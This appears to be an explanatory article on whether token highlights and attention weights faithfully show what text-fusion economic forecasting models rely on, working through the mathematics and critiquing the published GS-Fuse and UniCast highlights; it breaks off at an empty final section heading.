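# Do token highlights show what a text-based economic forecasting model relies on?

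## Token highlights, text-fusion forecasting and the meaning of "faithful"

Text-fusion forecasters are machine-learning models that predict a series of numbers from its past values and an accompanying text. In economics, the series might be a stock index or a Treasury yield, and the text might be a central bank statement or an inflation release. Some researchers who build these models publish token highlights alongside the accuracy figures. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model processes text. A token highlight is a copy of an announcement that marks the tokens some module of the model scored highest.

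The Federal Reserve's statement of 28 October 2026, which appears in full in Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026), contains a sentence of three words about inflation. Suppose that a model takes in the statement, forecasts a rise in Treasury yields, and comes with this display:

> **Inflation** remains **elevated**.

The highlights show only the scores inside one module, so they don't establish that the model forecast higher yields because the Fed had described inflation as elevated. That explanation is easy to accept because an economist might reason the same way, but it depends on everything that happens between the announcement and the forecast. Since 2019, researchers who study language models have disputed whether such scores explain a model's output, mostly in tests on text classifiers. Forecasting models add a complication, because past prices alone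 may be enough for a respectable forecast.

### How a text-fusion forecaster works

A text-fusion forecaster has four parts. A text encoder, usually a language model pretrained on general text, turns the announcement's $m$ tokens into $m$ vectors (lists of numbers). A time-series encoder does the same for the last $L$ prices or yields. A fusion module combines the two sets of vectors, and a decoder converts the result into forecasts for the next $H$ time steps. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the forecasting error, commonly the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Some designers freeze both encoders, so that training changes only the smaller modules around them. *GS-Fuse* (Zhang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to forecasting market reactions to US economic announcements.

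Fusion modules differ considerably. *Semantics or Structure?* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes three designs. The forecaster TATS uses early fusion. It compresses the text for each time step into a vector and attaches that vector to the numeric history as extra columns, so one network processes both. MM-TSFLIB uses late fusion, in which a network forecasts from the numbers and the model then blends a text vector into the network's output. AURORA condenses the text into ten vectors and feeds them into the time-series network through cross-attention, explained below.

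These choices limit what a highlight could show. If a model compresses a whole text into a single vector before fusion, the fusion module has no separate weight for each word. The highlight would then have to use weights from the text encoder, which computes them without any information about prices. In AURORA, the fusion weights apply to ten condensed vectors, and tracing them back to words takes another step.

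It also matters whether a module lies on the forecast path, the chain of computations that leads from an input to the forecast when the model is in use. A module may help shape the model during training but contribute nothing to a particular forecast, and its scores can still be shown as token highlights.

### Attention weights and alignment scores

Most highlights come from one of two kinds of score. The more familiar is the attention weight, a non-negative number by which a model averages the representations of its inputs. The standard version comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. It starts from a query vector $q$ and, for every token $j$, a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The model computes all of them from its current representations by means of learned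 matrices. Three steps follow:

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{s_i}}, \qquad o = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j v_j$$

The score $s_j$ is the dot product of query and key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with that number; very large scores would leave training with almost no gradient to work with. The middle step, the softmax, turns the scores into weights $a_j$ that are all positive and sum to one. The output $o$ is the weighted sum of the values. For many queries at once, Vaswani and colleagues stack the vectors into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ and write the whole operation as

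$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

If the three words of the Fed's sentence are the tokens and their scores are 2, 0 and 1, the softmax gives weights of about 0.67 for "inflation", 0.09 for "remains" and 0.24 for "elevated". A display that shades the two words with the highest weights would look like the one above.

In cross-attention, the query comes from one input and the keys and values from another. Vaswani and colleagues used it for translation, with queries from the translation being generated and keys and values from the source sentence. In a forecaster, the query may come from a time step in the price history and the keys and values from the announcement, so that $a_j$ is the weight of token $j$ in the output for that time step. Each token can instead be a query over the price history. The weights for each token then sum to one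 across time steps, so ranking the tokens requires a further rule.

Each token also usually has more than one attention weight. The original Transformer runs eight attention calculations ("heads") in parallel in each layer, and its decoder has six layers of cross-attention, so there are 48 weights for each pair of output position and input token. Whoever draws the highlight has to pick a head and a layer or average over them, and different choices can highlight different words.

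An alignment score measures the similarity between a token's representation and that of something else, such as a time step. A common form, and the one in Zhang and colleagues' model, is

$$c_{j\ell} = \frac{z_j \cdot u_\ell}{\tau}$$

where $z_j$ is the vector for token $j$, $u_\ell$ the vector for time step $\ell$, and $\tau$ a positive constant, the "temperature". Both vectors have length one, so the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them and lies between −1 and 1. A smaller $\tau$ exaggerates the differences between scores. Designers usually train these vectors with a matching loss, a penalty that falls when an announcement's tokens resemble the price steps that belong with it and differ from those of other announcements. An attention weight multiplies a value vector that passes on to the next layer. An alignment score need not multiply anything that reaches the forecast.

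### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that writers on explanation had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In a forecasting model, a faithful highlight correctly shows what the forecast depends on.

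A highlight may look plausible and still misrepresent what the model relied on, because readers judge plausibility by what they already know. Anyone who follows bond markets knows that inflation matters to yields, so a highlight on "inflation" looks right for any model, even one whose forecast doesn't depend on the text. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with these highlights, since the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system decided.

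*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the dispute, describes a less artificial case. Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers on gender-biased data and penalised them for placing attention on words such as pronouns. The classifiers kept using those words even though they no longer showed up in the attention maps, and people who saw the maps wrongly thought the classifiers were unbiased. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when someone acts on it, as a judge might when given a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

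The opposite mismatch, a faithful highlight that looks implausible, occurs because a model need not solve a problem as a person would. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) makes this point about Transformers in general. Suppose the layout of the Fed's header had changed in a year when yields began to climb. A model trained across the change could come to rely on the header, and a faithful highlight would then mark "For release" and leave "inflation" blank. The display would seem to be at fault, though the actual fault would be the model's reliance on the header. Bibal and colleagues report that one set of classifiers placed a significant amount of attention on punctuation. This is implausible, but that alone does not show whether the classifiers were using the punctuation.

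Human judgement is therefore the wrong test of faithfulness. As Jacovi and Goldberg remark, people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need one. Researchers instead test faithfulness indirectly, using assumptions that the same paper sets out. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason alike, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. Another is that a model's explanations should be similar when its inputs and outputs are similar. Heat-maps, which include token highlights, also assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse that last assumption, and it fits ordinary language poorly. For example, "elevated" bears on yields only because "inflation" comes before it.

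They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so it will always fail on some input. It is more useful to establish how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs. Highlights might be reliable for rate decisions but unreliable for producer-price releases.

### Four claims that readers draw from a highlight

Much confusion about highlights comes from treating several different claims as one. With a marked announcement in view, a reader may believe any of the following:

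1. The use claim: the forecast depends on the text at all.
2. The ranking claim: the forecast depends on the marked tokens more than on the others.
3. The direction claim: the marked tokens pushed the forecast up, or pushed it down.
4. The market claim: these words moved the market.

A highlight provides no evidence for the use claim. Softmax weights sum to one however little the text contributes, so a display can always show some tokens at the top, even if the model would make the same forecast without any text. Developers commonly support the use claim by comparing the full model with a version whose text branch they have switched off. Sridhar and colleagues object that any fixed output from the text branch, whatever the words, could improve the forecasts just as much. A text-swap test checks the claim more directly by replacing the whole announcement with another while keeping every numeric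 input the same.

The ranking claim presupposes the use claim and adds a comparison. For it to hold, removing the marked words must change the forecast more than removing an equal number of unmarked words.

Attention weights can't support the direction claim because they are never negative. "Elevated" could have a weight of 0.24 in a forecast of rising yields while pulling that forecast down. Alignment scores can be negative, but a negative score means that two vectors point in different directions, which alone doesn't show that the token lowers the forecast.

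Even a perfectly faithful highlight would not settle the market claim, which is about the world outside the model. Xinhua's *U.S. Fed holds interest rate steady ahead of midterm elections* (2026) reports that the Fed's decision to hold rates on 28 October matched market expectations; stock indexes kept steady, and bond yields and the dollar rose slightly. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) shows that the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, repeated much of the statement almost word for word that same day, including the sentence on inflation. He added that energy prices had risen again in recent weeks and that he was unwilling to call financial conditions tight. Attributing a slight rise in yields to three words of the written statement would require finely timed prices and a measure of what traders already expected, and a forecaster's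 internal scores contain neither.

### The main views, and the alternative to attention

Researchers have taken four broad positions on attention weights, mostly with the ranking claim in mind:

- The weights show which inputs matter. Bibal and colleagues list a run of early papers that used them this way, and Vaswani and colleagues had suggested that attention might make models more interpretable as a side benefit.
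- The weights do not explain predictions, as Jain and Wallace (2019) concluded from experiments on trained models.
- The weights can offer one possible explanation among several, under conditions that researchers can test, as Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year.
- Attribution methods should replace the weights for this purpose, which is the position of Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*.

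The answer may also vary with the task. Bibal and colleagues describe work by Vashishth and colleagues in which altering the attention weights seriously harmed performance on tasks with two text sequences, such as translation, while in single-text classification attention acted more like a simple gate. A forecaster with cross-attention also has two inputs, but that does not show that its attention weights matter as much as they do in translation. It may predict yields quite well without the announcement, whereas a translator needs the source sentence.

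An attribution method assigns each input a share of the output or an influence on it. Let $f(x)$ be one forecast, say the yield at a chosen future time step, and $x_j$ the vector that represents token $j$ at the model's input. Three simple measures are

$$\lVert \nabla_{x_j} f(x) \rVert, \qquad \nabla_{x_j} f(x) \cdot x_j, \qquad f(x) - f(x_{\setminus j})$$

The gradient $\nabla_{x_j} f$ describes how the forecast responds to a tiny change in the token's vector. Its length measures sensitivity and has no sign. Multiplying the gradient by the vector itself gives a signed estimate of what the token contributed, which Bastings and Filippova call saliency to distinguish it from sensitivity. The third measure, deletion, subtracts the forecast for $x_{\setminus j}$, the input without token $j$, from the forecast for the full input. If the model forecasts a yield of 4.10 percent from the full statement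 and 4.04 percent without "elevated", the word's deletion score is +0.06 percentage points. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between a neutral baseline and the real input, because the gradient at the real input can be close to zero even for a token that matters.

Bastings and Filippova prefer these measures because they typically cover the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one point within it. They concede that deleting words may change the forecast only because the resulting sentence is unlike anything in the training data. Redundancy is another problem. Kadem and Zheng note that when two components of a network do the same job, removing either one changes little and removing both changes a lot. Words can be redundant in the same way. The October statement mentions high inflation and, in the next sentence, the need to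 bring inflation back to 2 percent, so deleting either passage might have little effect on a model's forecast.

Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings). They trace many such disagreements to choices that users seldom see, such as how a method represents a missing input and which reference point it compares the prediction with. For example, a deletion score for "elevated" depends on whether the tester replaces the word with a blank, a mask symbol or "subdued".

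## A published case: highlighted Federal Reserve and producer-price announcements

Zhang, Chun and colleagues published highlighted announcements for GS-Fuse and the equations that produce its forecasts, so readers can check the highlights against the equations. The model works with prices at five-minute intervals and forecasts the half trading day, one day or two days after a release. It covers three stock indexes and the yields on one-month and five-year Treasury securities. The announcement categories and price data come from *CAMEF* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier forecasting model with two of the same authors.

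### The two announcements

In an appendix, Zhang, Chun and colleagues picked two announcement texts, or "scripts", at random and examined the tokens that the model's alignment module had ranked highest, to see whether those tokens were economically meaningful or boilerplate.

The first script summarizes a decision by the Fed's rate-setting committee to keep its target for the federal funds rate at 0–0.25 percent and end its asset purchases in October. The committee described a moderate expansion, with an improving labor market and inflation below 2 percent. The highlights the designers discuss include "federal funds rate target range", "0–0.25%", "labor market conditions" and "2% longer-run". The second script is a release on the producer price index (PPI), which measures the prices that producers receive. It lists price increases by sector for June 2021, such as 7.2 percent for transportation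 services. The highlights fall on "PPI", the names of most sectors, "increased" and every percentage.

From the first script, the designers infer that the module is sensitive to the policy rate and to the economic conditions that determine how the announcement affects markets. From the second, they infer that it picks up the size of each sector's price change, and they add that such details are what matter for market reactions. The highlighted words are plausible, but the designers move from that plausibility towards the ranking claim and even the market claim. The appendix includes neither the forecast for either announcement nor the price movement that followed.

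A highlight is also more informative when it leaves most of the text unmarked. GS-Fuse selects 256 "anchor" tokens from each script, which its designers estimate is about 30 to 50 percent of the total. The printed PPI passage has 73 words. If every occurrence of "PPI" and "increased" counts, the highlights they list cover 33 of those words, or 45 percent, and half of the remaining 40 are "the", "for" and "by". Any rule that marked nouns and numbers would produce much the same display. It is unclear how many tokens the display usually marks. The whole Fed passage fits within 256 tokens, so either it is an excerpt or the display has a stricter cut-off.

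Economic sense is a loose standard for judging highlights. None of the phrases that the designers discuss in the Fed script comes from the sentence on asset purchases, although ending the purchases was the only policy change in the passage. Highlights on that sentence would have looked at least as sensible.

Chance could account for part of the pattern. If a display marked 40 percent of tokens at random, and a script contained ten economically meaningful tokens, it would mark three or more of them about 83 percent of the time. Random marking would rarely pick out a whole phrase, however. It would mark all five words of "federal funds rate target range" about 1 percent of the time. An untrained version of the same scorer would be a fairer comparison. GS-Fuse scores tokens from the hidden states of a pretrained language model, which are vectors that represent each token in its context. These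 vectors usually differ between numbers and function words and are often similar within a phrase, so a scorer with random parameters might also mark whole phrases. Zhang, Chun and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the pattern came from training on market data.

The paper also does not test the ranking claim by deleting highlighted and unhighlighted phrases. Two scripts, from two of the six kinds of announcement in the data, are too few to show how often the highlights look sensible.

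The model may have trained on one of the two scripts. The designers describe both as held-out, meaning that the model did not train on them, but they split their data by date and used the first 60 percent for training. The Fed ended its asset purchases in October 2014, so the first script appears to date from that year, which falls in the first 60 percent of all five price series.

### Whether the highlight lies on the forecast path

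The equations raise a more basic difficulty, because they allow a reader to follow each quantity and see whether it reaches the forecast. By the printed equations, GS-Fuse makes a forecast in four steps:

1. A frozen language model turns each token $j$ of the announcement into a hidden state $h_j$. A frozen time-series model turns the price window before the release into a vector for each time step.
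2. Trainable layers bring both into a shared space of 1,024 dimensions and condense them into one event vector $t$ and one price vector $s$. Along the way, cross-attention brings information from the text into $s$.
3. A gate blends the two vectors, entry by entry, into a single vector $g$.
4. A small Transformer decoder turns $g$ into the forecast $\hat{Y}$ for all future time steps.

The last two steps are

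$$g = \alpha \odot t + (1-\alpha) \odot s, \qquad \hat{Y} = f_{\text{dec}}(g)$$

where $\alpha$ is a vector of gate values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means that the model multiplies matching entries. The decoder therefore never handles separate words. It works from one vector per announcement.

The alignment module, which supplies the highlights, does its work alongside these steps. It computes the alignment score $c_{j\ell}$ between every token vector $z_j$ and every time-step vector $u_\ell$, with a temperature of 0.2. It then computes three further quantities:

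$$p_{j\ell} = \frac{e^{c_{j\ell}}}{\sum_{n=1}^{L} e^{c_{jn}}}, \qquad \bar{u}_j = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p_{j\ell}\, u_\ell, \qquad b_j = \frac{e^{w \cdot h_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{w \cdot h_i}}$$

The weights $p_{j\ell}$ indicate which of the $L$ time steps token $j$ resembles most, and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average of the time-step vectors under those weights. The salience score $b_j$ depends on one learned vector, $w$, and the 256 tokens with the highest scores become the anchors.

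All of these numbers go into the matching loss during training, but none appears in the equations for the gate, the blend or the decoder. Deleting the alignment module from a trained copy of GS-Fuse would therefore leave exactly the same forecasts. Replacing $w$ with random numbers in that copy would change which tokens have the highest salience but not the forecasts.

Zhang, Chun and colleagues do not state whether the highlighted tokens have the highest salience scores or the strongest alignment to some time step. The conclusion is the same either way, because the model uses neither number to compute the forecast. The text itself can affect the forecast through $t$ and, by way of cross-attention, through $s$. It is quite possible that "0–0.25%" influenced the forecast for the first script, but its highlight comes from a calculation that the forecast does not use.

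The alignment also covers the wrong period to support the designers' inference. Their abstract describes aligning textual cues with future market trajectories, but in the equations the time-step vectors $u_\ell$ come from the input window, which ends when the announcement appears. A strong alignment therefore matches a token to prices from before anyone had read the announcement, so it can't show which words moved prices afterwards.

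These conclusions come from the printed equations, which don't specify how the model pools many token vectors into the single vectors $t$ and $s$, or whether the cross-attention layers have residual connections. If the code weights each token by its salience when pooling, then $b_j$ is used to compute the forecast, and the argument fails for highlights based on salience. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, affect how much text ends up in the price vector. Reading the released code, if it can be found, would resolve both questions. Changing $w$ in a trained copy and checking whether any forecast changes would also resolve the question about salience.

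### What trains the salience score

A score that plays no part in the forecast could still be a good guide to it, if training gave high scores to the words that help. The matching loss determines what training does here. For one anchor token it is

$$d_j = -\log \frac{e^{z_j \cdot \bar{u}_j/\tau'}}{e^{z_j \cdot \bar{u}_j/\tau'} + \sum_{n} e^{z_j \cdot u'_n/\tau'}}$$

where the vectors $u'_n$ are the time steps that belong to the other announcements in the same training batch, and the temperature $\tau'$ is 0.07. The loss is small when a token resembles the prices that preceded its own announcement more closely than it resembles the prices that preceded others. With a single competing time step that is equally similar, the loss is 0.69. If the token's own prices are more similar by 0.1, it falls to 0.21. In practice there are far more competitors: a batch of 32 announcements at the two-day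 horizon supplies 31 × 140 = 4,340 of them.

For a whole announcement, the loss weights each anchor by its salience:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j \in A} b_j\, d_j$$

Here $A$ is the set of anchors. To find out what this does to the scores, let $\theta_j = w \cdot h_j$ be the raw score of token $j$ before the softmax. Raising one raw score increases that token's weight and reduces all the others. The standard derivative of the softmax is $\partial b_i/\partial \theta_j = b_i(\delta_{ij} - b_j)$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. For an anchor token it follows that

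$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_j} = b_j\,(d_j - \bar{d}), \qquad \bar{d} = \sum_{i \in A} b_i\, d_i$$

Training moves each score against its gradient, so an anchor's score tends to rise when its matching loss is below the weighted sum $\bar{d}$ and to fall when the loss is above it.

A script with only two tokens, both anchors, might have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.5 and 2.0. The weighted sum is 1.25, so the gradients are 0.5 × (0.5 − 1.25) = −0.375 for the first token and 0.5 × (2.0 − 1.25) = +0.375 for the second. If each raw score moves against its gradient by the size of that gradient, the weights become about 0.68 and 0.32. The total loss drops from 1.25 to about 0.98 because weight moves to the token that was easier to match, even though neither token matches the prices any better.

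Training also tends to raise the scores of tokens outside the anchor set. These tokens add nothing to the loss, but their weights count towards the total of one, so the gradient for such a token is $-b_j\bar{d}$, which is never positive. Weight that moves to them is not counted in the loss, at least until they become anchors themselves.

The forecasting error does not appear in this derivation. The vector $w$ occurs only in the salience score, and its inputs $h_j$ come from a frozen language model, so the forecasting error does not train $w$. The vector learns which tokens are easy to match with earlier prices.

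Words that help match a text to past yields may not be useful for a forecast. For example, a target range of 0–0.25 percent places a statement in a period of near-zero interest rates, when one-month Treasury yields were also close to zero. The phrase could be very helpful for telling the right window of past yields from the other 31 in the batch and still add nothing to a forecast of the next two days. Conversely, words that report a surprise may be useful for a forecast but lose salience, because prices from before the release do not yet reflect the surprise and the words may therefore be hard to match.

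### How much the forecast depends on text

None of this bears on whether GS-Fuse uses the text at all. For that, its designers point to the gate. The gate follows an idea from the economist Clive Granger, that one variable is useful for predicting another if adding it reduces the forecasting error. During training the model makes two forecasts for each announcement with the same decoder, one from the blended vector $g$ and one from the price vector $s$ alone. The difference between their errors sets a target for the average gate value:

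$$\Delta = \text{MSE}(f_{\text{dec}}(s)) - \text{MSE}(f_{\text{dec}}(g)), \qquad r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\kappa}}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average absolute size of $\Delta$, and the designers limit $\Delta/\kappa$ to between -6 and 6. They call the forecast from $s$ the "TS-only" (time-series only) branch. The table gives the errors of this branch, the full model, and MOMENT at the two-day horizon. MOMENT is the pretrained time-series model inside this version of GS-Fuse, and the designers also retrained it by itself on the same task.

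| Series | MSE of MOMENT alone (×10⁻⁴) | MSE of "TS-only" branch (×10⁻⁴) | MSE of full GS-Fuse (×10⁻⁴) | Average text gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 85.06 | 6.70 | 6.60 | 51.55% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 538.6 | 18.53 | 18.16 | 52.89% |
| One-month Treasury yield | 19.93 | 3.99 | 3.84 | 60.68% |

The full model beats the "TS-only" branch by 1.5 percent on the S&P 500, 2.0 percent on the Dow and 3.8 percent on the Treasury yield. Mean absolute error on the yield falls by a larger 14.4 percent. Zhang, Chun and colleagues conclude that the model uses text selectively and draws on it more for short-term interest rates, as one would expect if bond markets react more strongly to economic announcements.

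The comparison does not isolate the text's contribution, because cross-attention brings information from the announcement into $s$ before the decoder makes its "TS-only" forecast. If the cross-attention layer has no residual connection, the price side of the model might even consist entirely of text vectors, with prices determining only their weights. The gain of 1.5 to 3.8 percent therefore measures the benefit of adding the event vector to a forecast whose inputs already include information from the text, and it could understate what the text contributes.

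The gap could also overstate it. The printed training objective scores the decoder on its forecasts from the blended vector, and in the final stage of training no term scores its forecasts from $s$ alone. Some of the gap may reflect the decoder's limited training on that input.

MOMENT's results add to the uncertainty. On the S&P 500, MOMENT alone has an error of 85.06, while the "TS-only" branch has an error of 6.70. On each of the three series, at least 99 percent of GS-Fuse's improvement over MOMENT is present before the gate adds the event vector. The words may have produced this improvement through cross-attention, but the additional layers, the new decoder or the different training schedule could also have produced it, and none of these requires informative text. Directional accuracy improves much less, from 52.37 percent with MOMENT alone to 56.03 percent with the full model on the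 S&P 500 at this horizon.

The target $r$ for the text gate is exactly 0.5 when the event vector makes no difference to the error ($\Delta = 0$), so a text gate of 51.55 percent does not mean that the announcement supplied half of the forecast. The target is 0.73 for an announcement whose gain equals the average gap and 0.27 for one with an equally large loss. The designers write that the target approaches zero when text is redundant or noisy, but by their formula it falls below 0.5 only when text makes the forecast worse. The average text gates for the two stock indexes are therefore close to the value for text that adds nothing.

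The 60.68 percent for the Treasury yield is further from that neutral value and goes with the largest gain in accuracy. But a gate value shows only how heavily the model weights the event vector, not whether that vector changes with the announcement, so Sridhar and colleagues' objection about fixed outputs applies here too. The designers present the gate's training signal as a measure of predictive usefulness, not as a full causal claim.

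### The case for the highlights

The best evidence for the alignment module is an ablation, in which the designers removed parts of the model and measured the error again. They compared the full model with versions that lacked the gate, the alignment of whole announcements, the alignment of individual tokens, or several of these at once. They also tested versions that used only text or only prices. The full model had the lowest error in every setting, and token alignment consistently reduced the error. The text-only and price-only versions did markedly worse than every version that used both.

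So the matching loss appears to help the model learn to forecast, and the training process may explain how. GS-Fuse trains first on prices alone, then on text alone, and then on both. The second stage adjusts the text layers to help predict prices, before any alignment. In the third stage, the forecasting loss and the matching loss adjust those layers together, with a weight of 1 on the forecasting loss and 0.2 on the alignment losses. Because the matching loss weights each token by its salience, highlighted tokens have more influence on how these layers change. If the forecast then uses the same token vectors, tokens with high salience could also be influential in the forecast, even though the salience score itself is never an input to it.

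That would make the highlights informative through correlation, which needs to be measured. A researcher could delete tokens one at a time from many held-out scripts and check whether deleting higher-salience tokens changes the forecast more. The ablation can't replace this test, because a loss may improve the shared layers as a whole regardless of which tokens it concentrates on. A useful control would be to retrain GS-Fuse with 256 randomly chosen anchors and equal weights. If the error stayed the same, alignment would be helpful but the ranking of tokens wouldn't matter.

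The correlation may also be weak because the matching loss rewards a token for resembling the prices before the announcement, which the model already has. A token whose vector largely repeats those prices adds little information. By Granger's standard, a word is valuable if it carries information that past prices lack, and the matching loss does not reward a token for that.

### UniCast: attention to "upward trend"

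*UniCast* (Park, Han and Hovy, 2025) draws a similar inference from a different kind of highlight. The model adds images and text to a frozen pretrained forecaster such as Chronos. Park, Han and Hovy tested it on series such as cash withdrawals, electricity demand and tourism, and they show heatmaps of the text encoder's attention weights next to the forecasts. When the text contains a phrase such as "upward trend" or "downward trend", that phrase has higher weights and the forecast moves in the corresponding direction. They take this as a sign that the text gives the model high-level guidance about trends.

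Unlike the scores in GS-Fuse, these attention weights are used in computing the forecast. The text encoder's output enters the forecaster through cross-attention, so changing the encoder's attention could change the forecast. The weakness in the evidence is that the text describes numbers the forecaster already has. For every window of past values, Park and colleagues had a language model write a short description of the trend and any seasonal pattern, which UniCast receives as its text. The words "upward trend" appear because the numbers were rising, so a model that ignored the description could extend the rise and produce the same pair of pictures.

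The encoder is also a frozen, general-purpose language model. UniCast adds only a trained prompt to it, which is a set of extra vectors placed before the text. Even without any training in forecasting, the encoder might attend strongly to "upward trend" in a short passage about a time series. Running the same descriptions through the encoder without the trained prompt would show how much of the pattern existed before UniCast's training.

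UniCast's accuracy figures also leave it unclear how much the text contributes. Across three datasets, the version that used images, through the CLIP vision encoder, but no text had an average MSE of 0.7214. Adding text through the language model Qwen reduced this to 0.7213. Using a larger language model, LLaMA, reduced it to 0.7065, about 2 percent below the version without text. This is some evidence that the text branch helps, but the LLaMA version has about 396 million trainable parameters and the Qwen version has 115 million, so the extra capacity could account for some or all of the gain. Changing "upward" to "downward" in the descriptions while keeping the numbers the same would show whether the forecasts depend on the words.

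## Mathematical analysis: what an attention weight leaves out

UniCast is the favourable case for token highlights, because the model uses its attention weights to compute the forecast. But how much a token contributes also depends on factors other than its weight. These factors appear in the equations of an attention layer, and several research groups have measured them in trained language models.

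### A token's contribution to the forecast

Consider a single attention head whose output goes straight to the forecast. It computes $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$, the average of the value vectors under the attention weights. If the later layers are linear, they turn $o$ into a forecast by taking its dot product with a fixed vector $\lambda$:

$$\hat{y} = \lambda \cdot o = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,(\lambda \cdot v_j) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\eta_j$$

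The value effect of token $j$, $\eta_j = \lambda \cdot v_j$, is the forecast the model would make if that token had all the attention. The token's direct contribution is $a_j\eta_j$, but a highlight shows only $a_j$. If the later layers are non-linear, $\lambda$ can stand for the gradient of the forecast with respect to $o$, and the formula then holds approximately for small changes.

Take an invented announcement of three tokens, "policy", "easing" and "inflation", and a model that forecasts the change in a Treasury yield in percentage points:

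| Token | Attention weight | Value effect | Direct contribution | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| policy | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| easing | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.30 | −0.41 |
| inflation | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The contributions add up to −0.04, a slight fall in the yield. A highlight would mark "policy", which has 60 percent of the attention and the smallest contribution. "Easing" accounts for the fall. "Inflation" has the lowest weight but pushes the forecast up more than three times as strongly as "policy" does.

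The deletion scores in the last column assume that removing a token leaves the raw scores and value vectors of the others unchanged. The softmax then shares out the missing weight among the remaining tokens, which gives

$$\hat{y} - \hat{y}_{\setminus j} = \frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(\eta_j - \hat{y})$$

The effect of deleting a token depends on how far its value effect lies from the current forecast. Without "policy", the weight of "easing" would rise to 0.75 and the forecast would drop to −0.25. "Policy" therefore still ranks last, but only narrowly, because its large weight was keeping the weight of "easing" down.

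### Different weights, same forecast

The weights 0, 0.68 and 0.32 would also produce a forecast of −0.04, since −0.68 + 0.64 = −0.04. A softmax never yields exactly zero, but it can come arbitrarily close. The weight of "policy" could lie anywhere between 0 and about 0.87 if the other two weights changed to compensate.

A change to the weights of $m$ tokens leaves the forecast the same only if the weights still sum to one and the weighted sum of the value effects does not change. Each condition removes one direction of change, so $m-2$ directions remain (one for three tokens, 98 for a hundred), or $m-1$ if all the value effects are equal.

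A real head outputs a vector instead of a single number, so a change in the weights must meet more conditions to leave the output unchanged. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that when the value vectors have $d_v$ entries, the weights can move in at least $m - d_v - 1$ independent directions without changing the head's output or anything the model computes afterwards. In BERT, a pretrained language model that much of this research uses, $d_v$ is 64, so a 256-token announcement would leave at least 191 such directions. The proof also covers the requirement that no weight be negative. Softmax weights are all positive, and a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive.

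If one token has nearly all the attention, the weights on the others can't fall much, so there may be hardly any room to change the weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds a further restriction by counting alternative weights only if the head's own computation could produce them. A head derives its weights from queries and keys, so it may be unable to set each one freely. Researchers have also searched for alternative weights in trained classifiers, which is a more direct way to find out how far the weights can move.

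The contributions in the table are correct for the set of attention weights the model used in each forecast, even though other sets have the same total. The proof shows only that different attention weights would not necessarily have changed the forecast.

Brunner and colleagues propose a partial remedy, "effective attention", which subtracts the component of the weights that doesn't affect the head's output. For texts shorter than 64 tokens, effective and raw attention in BERT are identical. The correlation between them falls as texts get longer, so the correction matters more for a full central bank statement than for a headline. Effective weights can be negative, however, so a display can't present them as shares of attention.

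### The size of the value vector

The value effects in the invented example differ by a factor of 20. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured how much value vectors vary in practice. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT and recorded the length of each token's value vector after the head's output matrix had transformed it. Within a head, the lengths typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average. Variation on that scale can reverse the order of two tokens with weights of 0.30 and 0.24, but not of two tokens with weights of 0.67 and 0.09.

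The discrepancy is much greater for the separator token, which marks the end of a passage and often has a very large attention weight. The rank correlation between its weight and the length of its value vector was −0.69, so the two tended to cancel out. The correlation was only −0.25 for commas and periods and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The separator's peak in BERT's middle layers also disappeared when Brunner and colleagues computed effective attention, which removes the inert component of the weights. A highlight on a separator or a period is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it.

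Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT's value vectors are shorter for common words. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. A word such as "the" can therefore have a substantial attention weight and still add little.

A vector's length only partly determines its value effect. A long vector contributes nothing to a forecast if it is at right angles to $\lambda$, and length doesn't show whether a contribution raises or lowers the forecast.

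### The direction of the effect

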